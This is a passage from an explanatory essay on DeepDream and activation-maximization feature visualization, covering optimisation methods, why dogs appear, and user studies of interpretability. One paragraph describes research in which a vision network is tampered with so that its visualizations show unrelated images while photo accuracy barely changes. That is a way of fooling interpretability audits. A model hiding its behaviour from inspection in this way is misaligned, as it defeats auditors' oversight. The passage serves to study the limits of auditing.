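This is zero exactly where $g$ is zero, so the peaks of the objective stay where they were. But the direction that counts as steepest changes, and so does the speed at which the picture moves along it. The basins of attraction around the peaks can therefore grow or shrink, and the same starting image can lead to a different peak. Blurring the gradient works this way with a fixed matrix, while Mordvintsev's normalisation adapts the matrix at each step as the strengths of the bands change.

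Olah and colleagues also represented the image by its frequencies, scaled to equal energy, and removed the usual correlations between colours. This approach, called preconditioning, made the pictures look much better and develop faster. The researchers couldn't tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving the results however long they ran it, which suggests that it was just slow, but preconditioning seemed to reduce fine noise even with every other safeguard switched off. Which explanation is right hardly matters for DeepDream, because ten steps per octave are far too few to reach a peak. The picture therefore depends mostly on which changes come first.

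### What later programs kept

The TensorFlow tutorial keeps the octaves but drops the carried detail. It shrinks the photo to 59% of its width, then enlarges the whole altered picture four times, by a factor of 1.3 each time. The picture ends up larger than the original, so the tutorial scales it back. The detail lost in the first shrinking is never restored, so any new sharpness has to come from the network.

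*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) dropped the sequence of sizes. Its program builds an image as the sum of components at resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224, all enlarged to full size. At every step it adjusts every component to make the image better match a text description, as scored by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. By the 2017 reading, this is preconditioning again. A value in a coarse component affects a large patch of the image, so its derivative is a weighted sum over that patch, in which fine speckle mostly cancels and broad changes add up. In the paper's comparison, optimising the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns, while the full method gave coherent pictures. The full method also kept the random shifts, of up to 56 pixels, and added pixel noise, and neither these disturbances nor the multiple resolutions were enough alone.

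In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used the same construction in a method they describe as inspired by DeepDream. They took the activations that a word such as "Jupiter" produces in one layer of Gemma 3, a model that processes both text and images. They then started with a plain grey image and changed it over 600 steps so that its activations in that layer pointed in a similar direction. Their program gives extra weight to the centre of the image at first, which encourages a single object instead of the scattered fragments typical of DeepDream.

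## Why strokes, eyes and dogs appear, and what they show about the network

The kind of fragment that appears in a DeepDream picture depends first on the layer. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* runs the program twice on the same sky photo, changing only the layer. The default layer, the output of module 4c, makes animal parts grow out of the clouds. Using `inception_3b/5x5_reduce`, a layer inside module 3b, breaks the sky into edges and textures that look a little like an impressionist painting.

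In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues amplify what lower layers detect in a photo of grazing antelopes and a painting by Georges Seurat, which produces strokes and simple ornaments. Higher layers tend to bring out complex features or whole objects.

### From edges to animal parts

Window size explains part of the difference. The 3b layer applies 1×1 filters to the output of module 3a, so its units have the same 59-pixel window as 3a's. Units in 4c have a 299-pixel window.

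But even a small window can fit a small head, since 59 pixels span 16% of the sky in the smallest octave. Depth also matters, because each convolution can combine the patterns found by the one before. A signal passes through at most 6 convolutions to reach the 3b layer and 13 to reach the output of 4c. *Feature Visualization*, which optimises images for one channel at a time, shows that edges come first in GoogLeNet, followed by textures, patterns and parts of objects. The notebook's two layers fall roughly at the texture and parts stages.

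Other networks also progress from simple patterns to complex ones. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, found edges and fine textures in the early layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier, then honeycombs and spirals, and finally fur, eyes and shapes like flowers or faces. They also tested a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer. Its first two layers responded most to dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth the patterns were complex and spread across the whole image.

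### Why so many dogs

Depth explains why parts of things appear, and the training photos help explain why those parts so often belong to dogs. About 120 of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition are dog breeds. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in 2012 to test whether programs could make fine distinctions, and kept the list unchanged afterwards. Breeds suit this test because they are hard to tell apart. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), a report on one team's entry in the 2012 contest, points out that different kinds of husky can look almost the same, while dogs of a single breed can look very different.

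The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann, in *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies*, attributes the dogs mainly to their share of the dataset, about 12%. That share seems too small to explain them on its own. Mordvintsev gave Bailey a somewhat different reason: so much of the network's capacity goes to telling breeds apart. Hertzmann also suggests that household objects appear less often, although ImageNet has plenty of them, because they don't share visual features the way birds share eyes and beaks. A soccer ball, a saxophone and an umbrella, for example, look very different.

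Together these points are a reasonable explanation for the dogs. A channel that responds to eyes, snouts or fur helps the network recognize every dog breed and many other animals, so training probably produces many such channels. DeepDream's objective adds up the squared activations of all of them, so many channels at once push a patch of cloud that faintly resembles a dog to look more like one. Neither Hertzmann nor Mordvintsev tested this by retraining GoogLeNet without the extra breeds.

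The closest thing to such a test is the version of GoogLeNet that MIT researchers trained on Places, a collection of photos of scenes. *Places* (2016) confirms that this version has the same architecture as the ImageNet version but different training data. It produced many of the pictures in the June 2015 post, and Mordvintsev told Bailey that its dreams tend to show buildings and landscapes instead of dogs and birds. Since the layers and windows are the same, the change of subject must come from the photos and their labels.

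The buildings often appear as separate towers and arches. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found that a network trained only to name scenes also learns to detect the objects that make them up, without object labels. The artist Mario Klingemann got a third subject by training a network on album covers, with skulls as one category. The network tended to turn any face into a skull.

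The starting photo also matters, because the program can only amplify patterns that already produce some response. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turn into buildings, and birds and insects appear in leaves. They don't say in the post which network made each picture, so the towers and buildings may come as much from training on the Places photos as from the horizons and rocks.

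### The dumbbell with an arm

Mordvintsev and colleagues also said these techniques could be used to check what a network has learned. A network should learn that a fork has a handle and two to four tines, and that its colour and orientation don't matter. They proposed checking this by looking at the image the network associates with a fork.

When Google's researchers had one of their networks generate images of dumbbells, every dumbbell came with a muscular arm attached. They concluded that the network had not learned to separate the dumbbell from the arm, perhaps because it had never been shown a dumbbell without someone holding it.

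This was a class image, made the same way as the banana, by raising the score of one named category. A layer dream has no target category, so it can't show that the network has learned a category wrongly. An arm in a dreamed cloud would show only that something in the layer responds to arms, which is not a fault in a classifier.

Even for the class image, the conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The arms suggest that arm-like patterns raise the dumbbell score, but they don't show whether the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor. Photos of dumbbells without arms would test this directly, but the post reports no such test, and its explanation in terms of the training photos is only a guess. The picture was still useful because the researchers could see from it what to check.

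### What one picture leaves out

The first difficulty with a layer dream is that it mixes all the layer's channels. Module 4c has 512 channels, and an eye in the picture could come from one of them or from dozens. *Feature Visualization* recommends the DeepDream objective for getting an impression of a whole layer, but uses single channels for most of its images. The June 2015 post describes layer dreams only as giving a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are.

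Optimising one channel removes the mixing, but a single image can still mislead. Olah and colleagues optimised an image for channel 143 in module 4a and got eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. They all had a fur-like texture, and the photos that activated the channel broadly confirmed that it responds to this texture. One of those photos showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

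Some channels respond to more than one kind of subject. Channel 55 in module 4e responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. An image of a cat's face would correctly show something that activates the channel, but it wouldn't show that the channel also responds to cars. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that individual channels may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

The constraints that make an image readable also affect what it shows. Without any, the result is mostly noise, but a strong constraint, such as a second network trained to produce realistic photos, can make it hard to tell which features come from the network under study. Even the reward for variety can add unrelated details, and Olah and colleagues give eyes as an example. An eye in an optimised image is therefore weak evidence by itself that the channel detects eyes.

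### Do the pictures help people predict a network?

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate what causes an activation from what only occurs alongside the cause. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so the photos that most activate an eye channel will be full of faces, and a viewer can't tell whether the channel responds to the eyes or the faces. An optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. Olah and colleagues made this argument in 2017, and Zhu and Cangelosi repeated it in 2025. By this argument, the arm in the dumbbell images would contribute to the score, even though it isn't part of a dumbbell.

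If the argument is right, people who study optimised images should be good at predicting how a channel responds to new photos. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly activated a channel, then picked which of two new photos activated it strongly. The references were either optimised images, made with the 2017 method, or ordinary photos.

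In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photos, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photos. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photos and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. The optimised images clearly helped, but less than the photos, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. Borowski and colleagues defend testing with photos, even though the references in one condition were photos too, because the purpose of an explanation is to show how a network handles natural images.

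Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photo that strongly activated a channel and made two versions, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering a different place. Participants had to say which version activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should choose the version with the eyes uncovered. Among the 323 people recruited online, those who saw optimised images were right about 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for those who saw other kinds of reference, including plain photos, and 60% for those who saw no references. So the optimised images helped slightly, but there was no sign of the special advantage that the argument predicts.

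In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the first kind of test to nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photos were more helpful than optimised images for every network. When they made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, by replacing the most extreme test photos with ones from the 99th percentile of activation, performance with optimised images fell almost to chance.

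These scores probably overstate how much people understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photos from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information. Participants should have scored 50%, but for one network, ResNet-50, they scored 60%, apparently because the weakly activating references let them rule out the wrong answer.

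The flaw makes the absolute scores less informative, but it doesn't seem to explain why photos did better. In one condition of the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones that they could use to rule out an answer. Photos still led, 73% to about 64%.

### Can the pictures be wrong?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that an optimised image doesn't have to reflect a network's normal behaviour. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet containing a classifier that tells photos from optimised images. In the altered network, a unit that responds to feathers in photos, for example, still does so, but it responds to donuts when an image is being optimised, so its visualization shows a donut. They could also make units display the *Mona Lisa*. Rearranging the visualizations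 of the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy on photos only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This result requires someone to tamper with the network, so it matters mostly to outside auditors. In a second test, Geirhos and colleagues used an unaltered GoogLeNet and compared the activations produced by an optimised class image, for example of a cat, with those produced by real photos. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the cat image was about as unlike cat photos as photos of other categories were. The similarity rose only in the last third. An image can therefore get a high cat score without being processed much like a cat photo. The test covered class images made from noise, whereas a DeepDream picture starts as a photo and may stay closer to one, at least for the first few steps.

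They also proved a general limit. Let $f(x)$ be a unit's activation for image $x$. At best, optimisation finds the images where $f$ is largest and smallest, along with the values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Very different functions can share all of these, so without further knowledge of the network, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2},$$

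which anyone can achieve by always guessing the midpoint. This is a worst case, and people in the earlier experiments did predict better than chance. But it means that any success depends on how trained networks happen to behave, which has to be measured. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network and not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always combining them with other evidence.

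### Research in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have since stopped maximizing activations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) record how each channel's activations are distributed for photos of a category, then change an image until its activations have a similar distribution. A picture covered in eyes would have far too many high values in an eye channel, so matching the distribution discourages the repetition typical of DeepDream.

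Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to identify the category of each image. For ResNet-50, CLIP was right for 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 13% for MACO, a leading earlier method, and 69% for real photos. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also got better ratings and more accurate descriptions. The method still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. Because it copies statistics from photos, it could also bring back incidental features that optimisation was supposed to remove, such as the grass behind an animal. When visualising channels inside the network, they therefore weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the channel.

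Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the tension between readable and faithful images as a problem of probability. If $p(x)$ describes how likely an image is to occur naturally and $s(x)$ is the activation of interest, they draw images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ the samples are ordinary images, and larger values favour stronger activations. Samples from this distribution show a range of images that activate the feature, whereas ordinary optimisation gives a single extreme example. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, supplies $p$, so the samples also depend on how well that model represents natural images.

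The image that produces the strongest response may be a poor choice for showing what a network detects. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts activity in the human brain. For a region that responds to faces, all five random starts produced facial features, but the image with the highest predicted activity wasn't clearly the most face-like. Its predicted response was about four times that of the one face photo they compared it with. They advise choosing a representative image by eye from several runs, which gives clearer pictures but also lets researchers pick the ones that match their expectations.

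Because some channels respond to both cats and cars, some researchers instead visualise features learned by a sparse autoencoder. This additional network re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies activation maximization to such features in a network that analyses images of patients' neurons.

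Colin and colleagues also used these features in a new test without the forced choice. Participants saw one optimised image, nine strongly activating photos and heatmaps marking where the feature responded in each photo. They then had to click where it would respond in a new photo, or describe it in words. The four general-purpose networks they tested all scored below a classifier of similar size trained on labelled photos. Since everyone saw all three kinds of evidence, the experiment can't show how much the optimised image contributed.

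*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests causes more directly. For each feature, the paper combines photos that activate it strongly and photos that activate it weakly with two reconstructions of an image, one with the feature turned down and one with it turned up. A description of the feature has to fit both the photos and the changes between the reconstructions. It then has to predict which of two images will activate the feature more.
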